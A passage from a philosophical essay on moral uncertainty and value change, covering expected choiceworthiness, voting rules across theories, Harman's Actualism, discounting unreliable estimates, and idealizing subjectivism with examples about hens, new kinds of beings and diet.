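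She could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right. That gives sensible answers for Sophie and Tracy, but it ignores how wrong an act might be. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole dose would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half a dose each would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a person's. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on either view, so it has no chance of being the right act. But it seems to be what a conscientious doctor would do, since each alternative has a 50% chance of being very seriously wrong.

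### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues' own rule takes account of both how credible a theory is and how much is at stake on it. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

where C(T₁) is the agent's credence in the first theory, CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory, and so on through every theory in which she has some credence. She should choose the option with the highest total. If we let Susan's numbers stand for choiceworthiness, and assume that human welfare counts the same on both views, giving the whole dose to Anne scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50. Giving it to Charlotte scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Splitting it scores 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5.

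The argument for this rule is that people already handle factual uncertainty in much the same way. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli imagines an asteroid with a one in a thousand chance of wiping out humanity and a million-dollar device that could deflect it. We should obviously build the device, even though we would almost certainly be wasting the money. He asks why a small chance of a terrible moral mistake should count any differently.

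MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to basic moral claims even if those claims, when true, are necessarily true. The same holds in mathematics, where someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a woman who thinks it would be wrong to eat a chicken if chickens were persons. She doubts that they are, but can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

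These are good reasons to take moral uncertainty into account, but Susan's case differs from the π example. Each digit turns up about equally often in π, which is a clear reason to set the chance at one in ten. Susan has no comparable reason to set her credence at exactly one half. Sepielli points out that the probabilities can be imprecise, and that arguments make moral claims more or less probable. If the doctrine of double effect is false, for example, one reason against pushing the man off the footbridge disappears, though others may remain.

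Maximizing expected choiceworthiness doesn't always lead to a compromise, either. Suppose that on one moral view every £1,000 the agent's fund gives to the hens does 3 units more good than the same money spent on health, and on another view it does 2 units less. If she has equal credence in each view, giving £1,000 to the hens does 0.5 units more good on average. If those figures hold for every £1,000 in the fund, she should give the hens everything. Susan's compromise has the highest expected choiceworthiness because half a dose does Anne nearly as much good as a whole one. The agent has a similar reason to divide her fund only if the first grants to a cause do more good than later ones, or if she should be averse to risk. MacAskill and colleagues leave that second possibility open.

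### When theories share no scale

Adding up choiceworthiness across theories requires a common unit. Some theories only rank options, and others measure the gaps between options in units that can't be converted into those of other theories. For these cases, MacAskill and colleagues use voting rules, treating each theory as a voter whose vote is weighted by the agent's credence in that theory.

When moral theories only rank options, one way to choose is the Borda rule. In one form of the rule, an option scores a point on each theory for every option ranked below it, and the points are weighted by the agent's credence in that theory. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in a theory that ranks A over B over C, and 40% in one that ranks B over C over A. A scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and B scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so she should choose B, which is first or second on both theories. But if C becomes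 unavailable, A scores 0.6 and B only 0.4, so her decision changes even though she was never going to choose C. The rankings don't show how much better one option is than another, so the rule uses the number of options between A and B as a rough substitute, and that number may have nothing to do with how much is at stake.

When theories measure how much better one option is than another, but in unrelated units, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting, which rescales the theories so that the options' values have the same variance on each. Ted Lockhart had earlier suggested, as a way of treating theories fairly, that in any situation the best options should count as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Sepielli objects that theories can't be treated fairly or unfairly, and that a scale imposed from outside doesn't show how the theories really compare. The second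 objection is strong when the theories really are comparable, because the rescaling could then get the comparison wrong. It is weaker when they aren't, which is the only case in which MacAskill and colleagues mean to use voting rules, but in that case it is hard to say what makes one rescaling better than another.

Some theories don't rank all the options. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.99% certain of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which one person's well-being can never be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. If she fills in the missing comparisons in every possible way and acts only when the same option always wins, she gets no answer. This is because one way of filling them in makes the headache a trillion times as important as the lives, which outweighs her near-certainty in utilitarianism.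 MacAskill and colleagues reply that the difficulty depends on the unjustified assumption that one can measure each completed version of the second view on utilitarianism's scale.

### Harman's denial

Harman (2015) argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* that moral doubts make no difference to what a person ought to do. If that is right, nobody needs a rule of this kind. Harman accepts, however, that factual beliefs do make a difference. If Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure, and it turns out to be poison, there is a sense in which she did what she should have done, and she isn't to blame.

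Harman's main argument starts from the premise that people are to blame for an act only if, given everything in their minds, they should not have done it. If moral beliefs help settle what people should do, then a man who is certain of a terrible morality should act on it, and he is not to blame when he does. Harman thinks he is to blame, so she concludes that moral beliefs don't help settle what people should do.

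Harman's alternative, Actualism, is that what people should do usually depends on their factual beliefs and the moral truth, regardless of their moral beliefs. In one of her examples, Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He has been listening to a conservative speaker who says that teaching women to drive is a grave wrong, and he now thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker is right. If the wrong would be grave enough, the view Harman rejects implies that he should break his promise. She thinks he should obviously keep it, and that his daughter could rightly resent him if he didn't.

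MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse. They would excuse Susan because she has done her best to work out what is right, which they don't think was true of Hitler. They also think people can be judged both by how well their choices fit their own moral beliefs and by whether those beliefs are true. Sepielli concedes more to Harman. He thinks it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi because he was very confident, and concludes that a decision rule should use well-grounded probabilities instead of the agent's actual confidence, so someone with a groundless moral conviction would have no excuse for acting on it.

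Sepielli's reply answers the argument from blame if well-grounded moral probabilities exist. It doesn't fully answer Harman's example of Bob. The speaker's view might deserve a probability of one in a million instead of 10%, but if teaching a woman to drive would be more than a million times as wrong on that view as breaking the promise, even this tiny probability will outweigh the wrong of breaking it. So the example also counts against letting a tiny credence in a view with enormous stakes decide what to do.

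Actualism has a different drawback for someone trying to decide. It makes what the agent should do with her fund depend on how much hen suffering really matters, which she doesn't know. Harman's account may still be true, since a correct account of what people should do needn't be one they can follow. But the agent could accept everything Harman says about blame and still want to know how to choose.

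### Chicken or vegetables

Writers on moral uncertainty have often defended vegetarianism with an argument like the one against the foie gras, adding that the pleasure lost by giving up meat is small compared with the wrong that eating it might involve. MacAskill and colleagues use a simple numerical example to show that this argument reaches its conclusion too quickly.

Harry is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal. The chicken would give him 0.01 units of benefit and the vegetarian meal 0.001, but eating the chicken would also count as 1 unit of harm to animals. On a view called Ordinary Morality, human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, so the chicken scores 0.01 × 10,000 − 1 = 99 and the vegetarian meal scores 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

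Harry also has some credence in the view that human and animal welfare matter equally. There are two natural ways to place this view on the same scale as Ordinary Morality. We can raise the value of a unit of animal welfare to 10,000, the value a unit of human welfare already has, or lower the value of a unit of human welfare to 1.

| Option | Ordinary Morality | Equality, with animals raised | Equality, with humans lowered |
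|---|---|---|---|
| Eat chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eat vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Eat nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be Harry's credence in equality and 1 − p his credence in Ordinary Morality. If equality means raising the moral value of animals, the chicken's expected choiceworthiness is 99(1 − p) − 9,900p, or 99 − 9,999p, while the vegetarian meal's is 10 on both views. The vegetarian meal is the better choice if 10 > 99 − 9,999p, so p must be above 89/9,999, or about 0.9%.

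If equality means lowering humans, the chicken scores 99(1 − p) − 0.99p, or 99 − 99.99p. The vegetarian meal scores 10(1 − p) + 0.001p, or 10 − 9.999p, which is higher only if p is above 89/89.991, or about 98.9%. So on this comparison Harry may eat the chicken even if he is 98% sure of equality, while on the first he should avoid it if he thinks there is a 1% chance of equality.

In the table, every figure for equality with humans lowered is the corresponding figure for equality with animals raised, divided by 10,000. Someone who was certain of equality would therefore make the same choices on either version, and would never need to know which one she held. The difference matters only to someone who is unsure. If G is how much better the chicken is on Ordinary Morality and H is how much better the vegetarian meal is on equality, the vegetarian meal wins when

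p > G / (G + H)

G is 89 throughout, but H is 9,910 on one comparison and 0.991 on the other.

MacAskill and colleagues treat these as two different theories, and think that ordinary moral argument has to settle how much credence each deserves. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019), MacAskill had already cited this variety of possible comparisons as one reason why nobody can argue directly from moral uncertainty to a practical conclusion. Sepielli argues that people often already have one comparison in mind. He imagines a student who learns how factory farms work and begins to suspect that what happens there is as bad as cruelty to human beings. She concludes that factory farming might be terrible, rather than that cruelty to humans might be less bad than she thought.

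He seems right about the student, and she is probably typical. But this shows only which version of equality she finds credible. Someone else could come to accept equality by deciding that the pleasure of eating matters much less than people suppose. A person who takes both versions seriously will usually end up closer to the student. Suppose Harry has 20% credence in equality. The vegetarian meal is the better choice if only about 0.7 of those 20 percentage points go to the version that raises the moral weight of animals, because much more is at stake on that version. MacAskill and colleagues find this result somewhat plausible, but worry about letting a very small credence decide the matter.

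Variance voting would remove the need to choose a comparison. If we measure the spread of values over just the three options in the table, both versions of equality look the same after rescaling, and the vegetarian meal comes out best when Harry's credence in equality exceeds about 49%. This threshold is moderate because the method makes the stakes on each theory about equal. If the student is right that far more is at stake on one theory, the method discards that difference, which is the most important thing she knows.

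Other considerations complicate the choice even when the comparison is clear. On some moral views it is good to bring happy animals into existence, and people who buy meat from well-kept animals cause farmers to raise more of them. The extra money spent on a vegetarian diet could also go to charity. MacAskill and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that giving about $3,200 to the right charity does as much good as saving a life in a poor country. A strict vegetarian diet that cost an extra $1.53 a week would use up that sum over forty years. They think the case against eating factory-farmed chicken largely survives these points, but it rests on judgements about how credible the various moral views are, as well as on uncertainty itself.

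### Why alien cases are worst

The agent does not need this kind of comparison to decide whether to keep her promise. If all her moral views favour keeping it, multiplying the stakes on any of them by 10,000 would not change her decision. The hens are a harder case, but the student's example suggests how she might proceed. She already has firm opinions about cruelty to people, and can ask whether a hen's suffering is comparably bad. These shared opinions give her a fixed scale for comparison while she changes her mind about the hens.

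Sepielli once hoped that shared rankings could fix the scale for theories in general, but he now accepts an objection from Toby Ord and Brian Hedden. Two theories may agree that A is better than B and B better than C, and even that the second gap is twice the first, while every gap is much larger on one theory than on the other. The scale was fixed in the student's case because she had in mind two particular theories that differed about farming but on which cruelty to humans was equally bad.

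An agent can't assume that a way of comparing moral views that works for humans will also work for beings of a new kind. Suppose that on one view the number of separate individuals matters, and on another the total amount of experience matters, however many individuals share it. A human has roughly one stream of experience, so the agent can compare the views by assuming that they give an ordinary human life the same value. But someone else might assume that the views agree about a single moment of pleasure, or about the worst suffering a being can undergo. These choices might lead to similar results for humans, but the results could differ by a factor of thousands for a being that has a thousand streams of experience or lives for a million years.

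Alien cases may also involve very large numbers, so a mistake about the scale gets multiplied. And the agent has no settled reaction that could help her notice when a comparison has led to an absurd result. If her calculations implied that she should break an everyday promise in order to spare her friend's houseplants, she would look for the error. But she might accept an equally bad result about the new beings because it didn't strike her as odd.

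### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate another problem with the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism but has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If we represent that view by making a lie infinitely bad, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity, and it would still be minus infinity if his credence in the absolutist view were one in a billion.

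Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting the conclusion or saying that a reasonable person would have zero or infinitely small credence in such a theory. MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. They don't believe absolutism, but Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have held something like it, and it would be overconfident to rule out that those two were right. Accepting the conclusion doesn't work either, because Doug should also have some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

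Their main reply is that factual uncertainty leads to the same problem. For example, there is some chance that an infinitely good heaven exists and admits only churchgoers, and they think nobody has a fully satisfactory way to handle such possibilities. They are probably right, and if so, the problem is no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from factual uncertainty. But it is still a reason to doubt any rule that has the problem, and the agent still has no solution to it.

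They add two suggestions specific to moral theories. First, absolutism may only rank acts, with no fact about how much worse a lie is than a death. Doug could then use the Borda rule, and his 1% credence would count as 1%. Second, utilitarianism and absolutism may agree about how bad a lie is, rather than about how good it is to save a life. Saving lives would then be enormously important on utilitarianism. On the figures MacAskill and colleagues give, Doug should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

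Finite stakes can have a similar effect. Suppose that a project would create a trillion new beings, and the agent has one-in-a-million credence in a view on which creating each of them is as bad as one human death. The expected loss would be a million deaths, which would outweigh almost anything else she could care about. Another view, in which she has a similarly tiny credence, might make creating each being as good as saving a human life. Her decision would then depend on which credence was slightly larger, and she has no idea which is. One could set an upper limit on how much value anything can have, but MacAskill and colleagues point out that the right choice would then depend oddly on facts about the past, such as how much of the limit previous events had used up, and would become bizarre close to the limit.

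### Discounting by reliability

The agent may do better to question her estimates before she uses them, and to rely on them less where her experience fits the case badly. There is a standard formula for doing this:

adjusted value = baseline + r × (estimate − baseline)

r = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The baseline is the value she would expect an option of this sort to have before examining it closely. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The prior variance describes how widely the true values of such options spread around the baseline, and the error variance describes how far her estimates usually are from the true values. If she makes no errors, r is 1 and she should accept her estimate unchanged. As her errors grow, r approaches 0 and the adjusted value approaches the baseline.

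Suppose the baseline is 0 and the prior variance is 4. She estimates a familiar option at 5, with an error variance of 1, so r is 4/5 and the adjusted value is 4. She estimates an alien option at 20, with an error variance of 36, so r is 4/40 and the adjusted value is 2. The familiar option is the better choice, although her first estimate of the alien one was four times as high.

The discount also corrects for the optimizer's curse, which the decision analysts Smith and Winkler described in 2006. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to be disappointed, even if her estimates are right on average, because an option is more likely to come top when she has overestimated it. Suppose a familiar and an alien option are both worth 0, and her errors follow a bell curve with the variances above. She will pick each about half the time, and on average she will have overestimated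 the familiar one by about 0.13 when she picks it and the alien one by about 4.7. The overestimate grows as she considers more options. If she considered ten alien options, all worth 0, the highest estimate would average about 9.

If the baseline and the variances are right, the adjusted values don't have this bias. Using them is also consistent with maximizing expected choiceworthiness, because the adjusted value is what a well-informed person would expect the option to be worth after seeing the estimate. The mistake was to treat a first impression as an expectation. For the same reason, someone whose credences already allow for her unreliability shouldn't apply the discount again.

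Discounting can help with enormous stakes, but only if the likely error grows with the estimate. With a fixed error variance of 36, an estimate of 10,000 still has an adjusted value of 1,000. But if her typical error is 30% of the estimate, an estimate of 20 has a typical error of 6, which gives the same variance of 36 and the same adjusted value of 2. An estimate of 200 then has an error variance of 3,600 and an adjusted value of about 0.2. Beyond a certain point, the larger an estimate is, the less it should move her. This assumes that true values follow a bell curve, on which extreme values are very rare. If options of enormous value are more common than that, she would be wrong to discount them so heavily.

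### Where the numbers come from

The agent can't measure her errors against known answers, so the figures she puts into the formula are moral judgements too. For the alien option, r is 0.1, so the baseline gets nine tenths of the weight and her estimate gets one tenth. If she moves the baseline from 0 to 10, the adjusted value rises from 2 to 11. If she thinks beings of this kind usually have bad lives and sets the baseline at −5, the adjusted value falls to −2.5.

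The prior variance matters as much. The familiar option wins if the variance is 4, but the alien option wins if it is above about 10.7. A prior variance of 4 means that options worth as much as 20 hardly ever occur. She may have got that impression from a lifetime of ordinary choices, which tell her little about how good or bad things could be for beings unlike anyone she has met.

Caution of this kind can also hide a preference for the status quo. Suppose the agent estimates the benefit of moving a flock of hens out of cages at 20, discounts it to 2, and declines because the move would cost 3. She can test her reasoning by imagining that the hens are already out and someone proposes to save 3 by caging them. She should now discount the harm of caging from 20 to 2 and accept the proposal. If she would refuse, she favours the existing arrangement in both cases and isn't only being cautious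 about her estimates. If she would accept, she passes this test, but her baseline of 0 still amounts to assuming that cages make little difference to hens. Discounting towards zero favours those whose interests she understands over those whose interests she doesn't.

People can also misjudge which of their opinions are reliable. Harman describes a slaveholder in the early 1800s, Bernard, who beats his slaves every week if he thinks they have worked badly. He is 90% sure that morality requires this, but he has begun to hear abolitionist speeches and thinks there is a 10% chance that the beatings are deeply wrong. Harman thinks he should stop, but not because of his moral credences. If Bernard discounted unfamiliar moral views, he would trust the practice he has followed all his life and give little weight to what the abolitionists say. He needs to ask where his confidence came from, and he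 would find that he learned it from people who profited from slavery.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is an early formal model of a similar idea in AI research. In it, a machine relies on its stated goal only in the settings for which its designers wrote it. Suppose designers tell a robot to collect everything lying on the ground, and have a littered park in mind. The instruction is good evidence of what they want in the park, but poor evidence of what they want at a street market where traders lay out their goods on blankets, because they never considered that case. The agent could likewise treat her principles as summaries of what she cares about in the situations she had in mind when she adopted them. But the robot's designers have wishes about the market that they could state, while the agent may have no further wishes about the new beings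 for her principles to summarize.

### Different procedures for different cases

The agent might use different procedures in different domains because her judgement is better in some than in others. She could act directly on her values in familiar cases, weigh and discount moral views in less familiar ones, and follow fixed rules in cases unlike any she knows. MacAskill and colleagues do something similar when they change the decision rule according to whether moral theories measure how much better one option is than another, and whether they do so on a common scale. They compare this to factual uncertainty, where one might maximize expected value if one has definite probabilities, but choose the option with the best worst outcome if one has no idea what the probabilities are.

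A fixed rule can be better than judgement even when it is crude. Suppose that the agent adopts a rule never to create a being whose distress she couldn't recognize. Following the rule would be a mistake 20% of the time, while her own judgement is wrong in 5% of familiar cases and 40% of alien ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, she should use her judgement in familiar cases and the rule in alien ones. She doesn't know these percentages, but to choose the rule she only needs some reason to think that her judgement would do worse. One such reason would be that her opinion about a new being changes each time someone describes it differently.

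Rules and constraints have their own difficulties. Almost any act has some chance of violating a constraint, so if she must avoid every such chance, she cannot act, and even doing nothing may violate one, which is Doug's problem again. If she allows a small chance instead, she needs a cut-off, say 5%. Two projects that each have an independent 4% chance of creating miserable beings will then both pass, even though the chance that at least one of them does so is 7.8%, which would rule out a single project.

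She also has to decide which procedure applies. Her fund can pay for a health programme for people or better conditions for hens, and the first is more familiar. If she judged the first directly and applied a cautious rule to the second, she couldn't compare the results. A boundary between procedures also creates a temptation, because someone who dislikes a rule's answer can call the case familiar and rely on her judgement instead. Discounting each estimate separately is the better method for the fund because it avoids a sharp boundary and lets her compare all the options on one scale. She can still use rules in everyday life to save time or resist temptation, as long as she chooses them for their expected results.

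She can't discount sensibly for the new beings because she has no idea what the baseline or the variances should be, so rules become more attractive. But she may also be unsure which rule to follow, and then how to choose between rules. MacAskill and colleagues point out that people run out of such doubts after a few levels, since even the fourth is hard to understand. Sepielli thinks the higher-level rules will often converge on one act, or at least on a short list. He accepts that when they don't, a person may have to act without any rule. Here, the rules seem more likely to converge on what to exclude. The agent's moral views and decision rules might all count against creating a trillion beings at once without knowing whether they can suffer, even if they conflict on whether to create ten.

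Her rules also come from experience with people. A rule against making someone worse off applies only if someone would otherwise have been better off, and a rule requiring consent can't apply to beings who don't yet exist. The rule about distress she couldn't recognize is less vulnerable because it depends on the limits of her own knowledge, which she can judge better than the value of the new lives. Even so, she would be making a moral judgement that unrecognized distress is worse than losing whatever good those lives might have contained.

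## What makes a change of values an improvement

Suppose the agent spends a year visiting farms and reading about animal minds, and comes to think hen suffering matters ten times as much as she used to think. She would probably call this an improvement. But someone who spent the same year working in a slaughterhouse might come to care less about hens and think he had improved too. What would make either of them right depends on what values are, and philosophers disagree about that.

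### Closer to the moral truth

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and that values improve by getting closer to those facts. Suppose that keeping a hen in a cage for a year is as bad as taking a day from a human life. If an agent used to put the figure at one hour and now puts it at ten, her values have improved. But if the true figure is two hours, they have got worse, because her error has grown from one hour to eight.

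On a realist view, whether a change improves an agent's values doesn't depend on her reasons for making it. A blow to the head could happen to give her better values, although she would have no good grounds for trusting them. Realism gives "improvement" a clear meaning, but the agent can't compare her values with the moral facts directly, so she has to judge her progress in some other way.

Gloor, in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, suggests a way to make moral realism easier to test. He rejects realism, but thinks the version most worth taking seriously amounts to a prediction that philosophically sophisticated people would come to agree after ideal reflection. Many realists would reject this definition because they think everyone could reflect carefully and still agree on a mistake.

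### What one would value with better information

Idealizing subjectivists deny that there are independent moral facts. They think that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after a specified improvement, such as learning all the relevant facts. The "because" separates them from realists, who can agree that a fully informed person would value the right things, but think she would value them because they were already valuable.

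On this view, people can be wrong about their values even if there are no moral facts. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Gloor quotes, imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot without feelings. If he found out, he would stop caring about its happiness. Carlsmith also imagines a woman who passionately supports a cause, but would drop it if she realised that she supported it only to impress a friend.

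In 2005 David Enoch objected that subjectivists have no good reason to idealize anyone's desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains the objection using Enoch's example of a watch. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time, which the watch may fail to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is hard to see why anyone should correct them first. A subjectivist could use uncorrected desires instead, but then it would be good for someone to drink a glass of petrol that he had mistaken for gin.

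Sobel replies on behalf of subjective theories of well-being. If someone wants a thing only because she has a false picture of it, in a sense she doesn't want the thing as it really is. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and try them in different orders. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and we can see why they help without knowing which flavour she will prefer.

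That is a good reason to give people accurate information, but most subjectivists want idealization to do more than correct factual mistakes. The man with the robot only needs to learn a fact, but the woman in Aird's example, who values both welfare and rights, may know what each option involves and still be torn. To make her values consistent, an idealization has to favour some of them over others, and accurate information doesn't settle which. The agent has the same problem when she weighs hens against people.

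It may also be impossible to give anyone all the information. In papers published between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel doubted that one person could have an accurate impression of every life open to her. Sobel's example was a first kiss. A person might have many different first kisses, but once she has experienced several, she can't find out what another would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone. If her memory were erased after each one, she couldn't compare them. Sobel still thought in 2009 that informed-desire theories were the most plausible accounts of well-being available.

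The difficulty is greater for new kinds of beings. To learn what it is like to have a thousand streams of experience, the agent might have to become something very unlike a human, and she would have to ask whether that creature's preferences should count as hers.

### Puppies or mirrors

Carlsmith illustrates this worry by imagining a version of himself who has full information and needs a galaxy-sized brain to hold it. In this altered self's favourite world, intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny, mirror-like machines. The machines compute something for which Carlsmith has no concept. His altered self says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see, but his altered self warns him that this would be a dreadful mistake.

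If his idealized values are authoritative, it seems he should choose the machines, since he would want them if he went through the same changes. But he would also want whatever a skilled brainwasher made him want. He needs a way to tell insight from corruption, and he thinks idealizing subjectivism has trouble providing one because of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

The circularity appears when one tries to choose a procedure for improving one's values. A subjectivist can't choose the procedure that most reliably finds the right values, because on her view the procedure is what makes values right. She could rely on her present opinions about how to reflect, but those opinions may conflict, and nothing would check them the way they check her other values. If she relies on what her idealized self would think, she must already know how to idealize herself. It doesn't help if people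 who have been through a procedure approve of it, because converts to a cult usually approve of their conversion. She could add safeguards, such as having ten copies of herself think for a thousand years and check each other's reasoning, but however many copies she used, she could still ask why she didn't use more.

Even if she chose a procedure, it might not lead to a single set of values. Reading a novel before a work of philosophy could leave her with different values than reading it afterwards. She could read ten books in more than 3.6 million orders, and if even a few of them would lead her to different values, full information doesn't determine which values are hers.

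The last problem, passivity, would remain even if the others had solutions. Suppose the agent has learned everything and asks what she should do. Deciding to do whatever she would choose with full information doesn't help, because she already has full information and still has to choose. Carlsmith notes that subjectivists can avoid this circularity by appealing to desires, which may arise without any decision. But a person with conflicting desires may still have to decide which to act on, and more facts may not help her.

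### Small steps, advice and commitment

One reply is to idealize in small steps, with each version of oneself approving the next. The agent might start by getting enough sleep and setting aside more time to think. Her rested self could then decide whom to consult. She can understand and assess these early steps, which makes this much safer than handing her decisions to a vastly larger mind. But small changes can add up, so the last version might have very different values from the first even if each version approved of the next. If each step replaced a random 1% of her values, only about 37% of the original ones would remain after a hundred steps.

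Alternatively, she could treat an idealized self as an adviser whose opinion is evidence about what is good but doesn't define it. Carlsmith similarly imagines a ghost of himself that can go anywhere and watch any life for as long as it likes. He trusts this ghost a good deal because it sees much that he misses but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts such advisers less as they become harder to understand. Several advisers may also agree on what to rule out. Even if his possible idealized selves disagree about the puppies, almost none of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be confident that this would be a mistake.

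This weaker use of idealization seems sensible, but it leaves open what makes the advice good. A realist can say that a better-informed adviser is more likely to know the truth. Carlsmith, a subjectivist of sorts, concludes that people must partly create their values. A friend of his was distressed to think that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self, because what the friend would value in other conditions is one more fact for him to respond to.

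On this view, some questions about what a person values have no answer until she commits herself. On those questions, she can't improve by getting closer to the answer, but she can still correct mistakes about things she already values and make commitments that fit together better. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how a choice that follows no standard could be more than arbitrary.

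The idea of creating one's values is easier to accept when the choice mainly affects oneself. Someone deciding between music and medicine may well have to make one of them matter more. But if the agent decides that the distress of the new beings doesn't count, they will still suffer just as much. She may feel that she isn't free to decide whether their distress counts. A subjectivist can say she feels this way because she already cares about suffering, but that explanation wouldn't apply to someone who didn't.

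### Doubt when judgements are not beliefs

Non-cognitivists go further than most subjectivists and hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude such as disapproval, rather than a belief about what is right or wrong. This makes it hard for them to explain what moral uncertainty is. MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to this problem, drawing on papers by Bykvist and Jonas Olson.

A belief about wrongness involves both how sure the agent is and how wrong the act would be. She might be 99% sure that breaking a trivial promise is slightly wrong, and 10% sure that keeping hens in cages is monstrous. To calculate expected choiceworthiness, she has to multiply how sure she is by how much is at stake. But an attitude of disapproval seems to have only one relevant quantity, its strength. If its strength represents how wrong she thinks the act is, something else must represent how sure she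 is, and it isn't obvious what.

A non-cognitivist could reply that when an agent doubts a moral judgement, she suspects that she would give it up if she improved in ways she now approves of. Her 10% would then be the chance that such improvement would make her horrified by cages, and the strength of her horror would represent how bad they were. This keeps probability and badness separate, but it makes moral doubt a prediction about how her attitudes would change. She might be certain that a year in a slaughterhouse would make her care less about hens, and still wonder whether she ought to care less. The non-cognitivist can say that she doesn't approve of the slaughterhouse's effect as an improvement, but the agent then has to decide which changes to approve of, which was Carlsmith's first problem.

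### Three conditions in place of one

Gloor thinks "moral uncertainty" is too broad a term because it covers conditions that call for different responses. Some people believe reflection would lead them to a definite answer but don't know what that answer is. They have reason to discount their present opinions and defer to the result of reflection. In the meantime, they can try to work out where reflection would lead, if what they learn is worth the delay. Someone who thinks it 60% likely that she would end up a utilitarian can weigh that possibility against the others much as she would weigh credences in moral theories.

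Other people's values may be under-defined, so that even someone who knew everything about them couldn't identify a single set of values as theirs. Gloor compares this with wanting to be athletic. Marathon runners and sprinters need different bodies, and nobody can discover which is truly athletic, but a person can prefer one and train for it. An agent with under-defined values might divide her fund between hens and people, just as someone unsure of the right answer might. But she would be dealing with her own indecision, since there is no right answer for her to miss. She could also commit to one view, or accept that part of her morality will stay vague.

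Finally, a person may be unsure whether realism is true. Some people think that their actions matter less if it is false, so they act as though it were true. Gloor calls this wagering on realism and pictures the moral options as a landscape in fog, with a single mountain if realism is true and several if it is false. Someone who sees several mountains and has no favourite loses nothing by exploring further to check whether they are parts of one. But someone who has already settled on a mountain could lose it, because long reflection might lead her to a different one.

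Suppose reflection would lead her to the true morality if there is one, and would otherwise replace her convictions with values she doesn't now share. If the possible gain and loss are equally large, she should reflect only if she thinks realism is more than 50% likely. If she has no convictions to lose, any chance of realism is enough reason to reflect, ignoring what she would lose by delaying.

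Gloor treats the gain and the loss as comparable because he thinks moral convictions are the same kind of thing whether or not realism is true. People care about concrete things such as relieving suffering, and they don't have to stop if others wouldn't come to agree. This is persuasive for someone who cares about hens for their own sake, but much less so for someone who most wants to do what is really right and would think her convictions worthless if no fact supported them. Gloor recognises that some people are like this, but he argues against acting on that wish.

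Gloor also doubts that reflection is ever neutral. His favourite setting for reflection is a comfortable retreat where the rest of the world is paused and an advanced AI adviser can simulate experiences for you. You could find out there what you would have believed if you had met the same arguments in a different order. But you would have to decide whether to bring companions, who might influence you, or risk being lonely. And because the pause means no hens would be suffering while you thought, you might lose the urgency that leads people to devote themselves to a cause. Gloor argues that if people can trust themselves to make these choices, they can also trust some of their moral convictions, which often concern matters they understand better.

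One reader of Gloor's post was confused about consciousness and other basic questions and expected future technology to reveal new arguments, so forming convictions now seemed unsafe to them. Gloor answered that having a conviction is little more than being very confident that one won't change one's mind, and that people with convictions sometimes change their minds anyway. This account makes convictions less dangerous, but it also makes them look more like the high credences he wanted to replace.

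Still, the distinction is useful because a person can be in different conditions about different matters. The agent has a firm conviction about her promise. She might expect more reflection to settle her view of the hens, while her values about the new beings may be under-defined. She can't easily tell the last two conditions apart, since in both she feels that she doesn't know. Gloor warns that this feeling may never go away, and that people sometimes put off forming a view because they expect it to.

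### Seeking values one cannot yet appreciate

People sometimes try to change their own values. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), by the philosopher Agnes Callard, discusses someone who sets out to learn to appreciate classical music. The learner can't yet hear what is good about it, and if she could, she wouldn't need to learn. So the music's value can't be her reason in the way that it is for someone who already loves it. Callard says that the learner has a proleptic reason, which makes partial sense to her now and which she will fully grasp only if she succeeds. The learner knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it.

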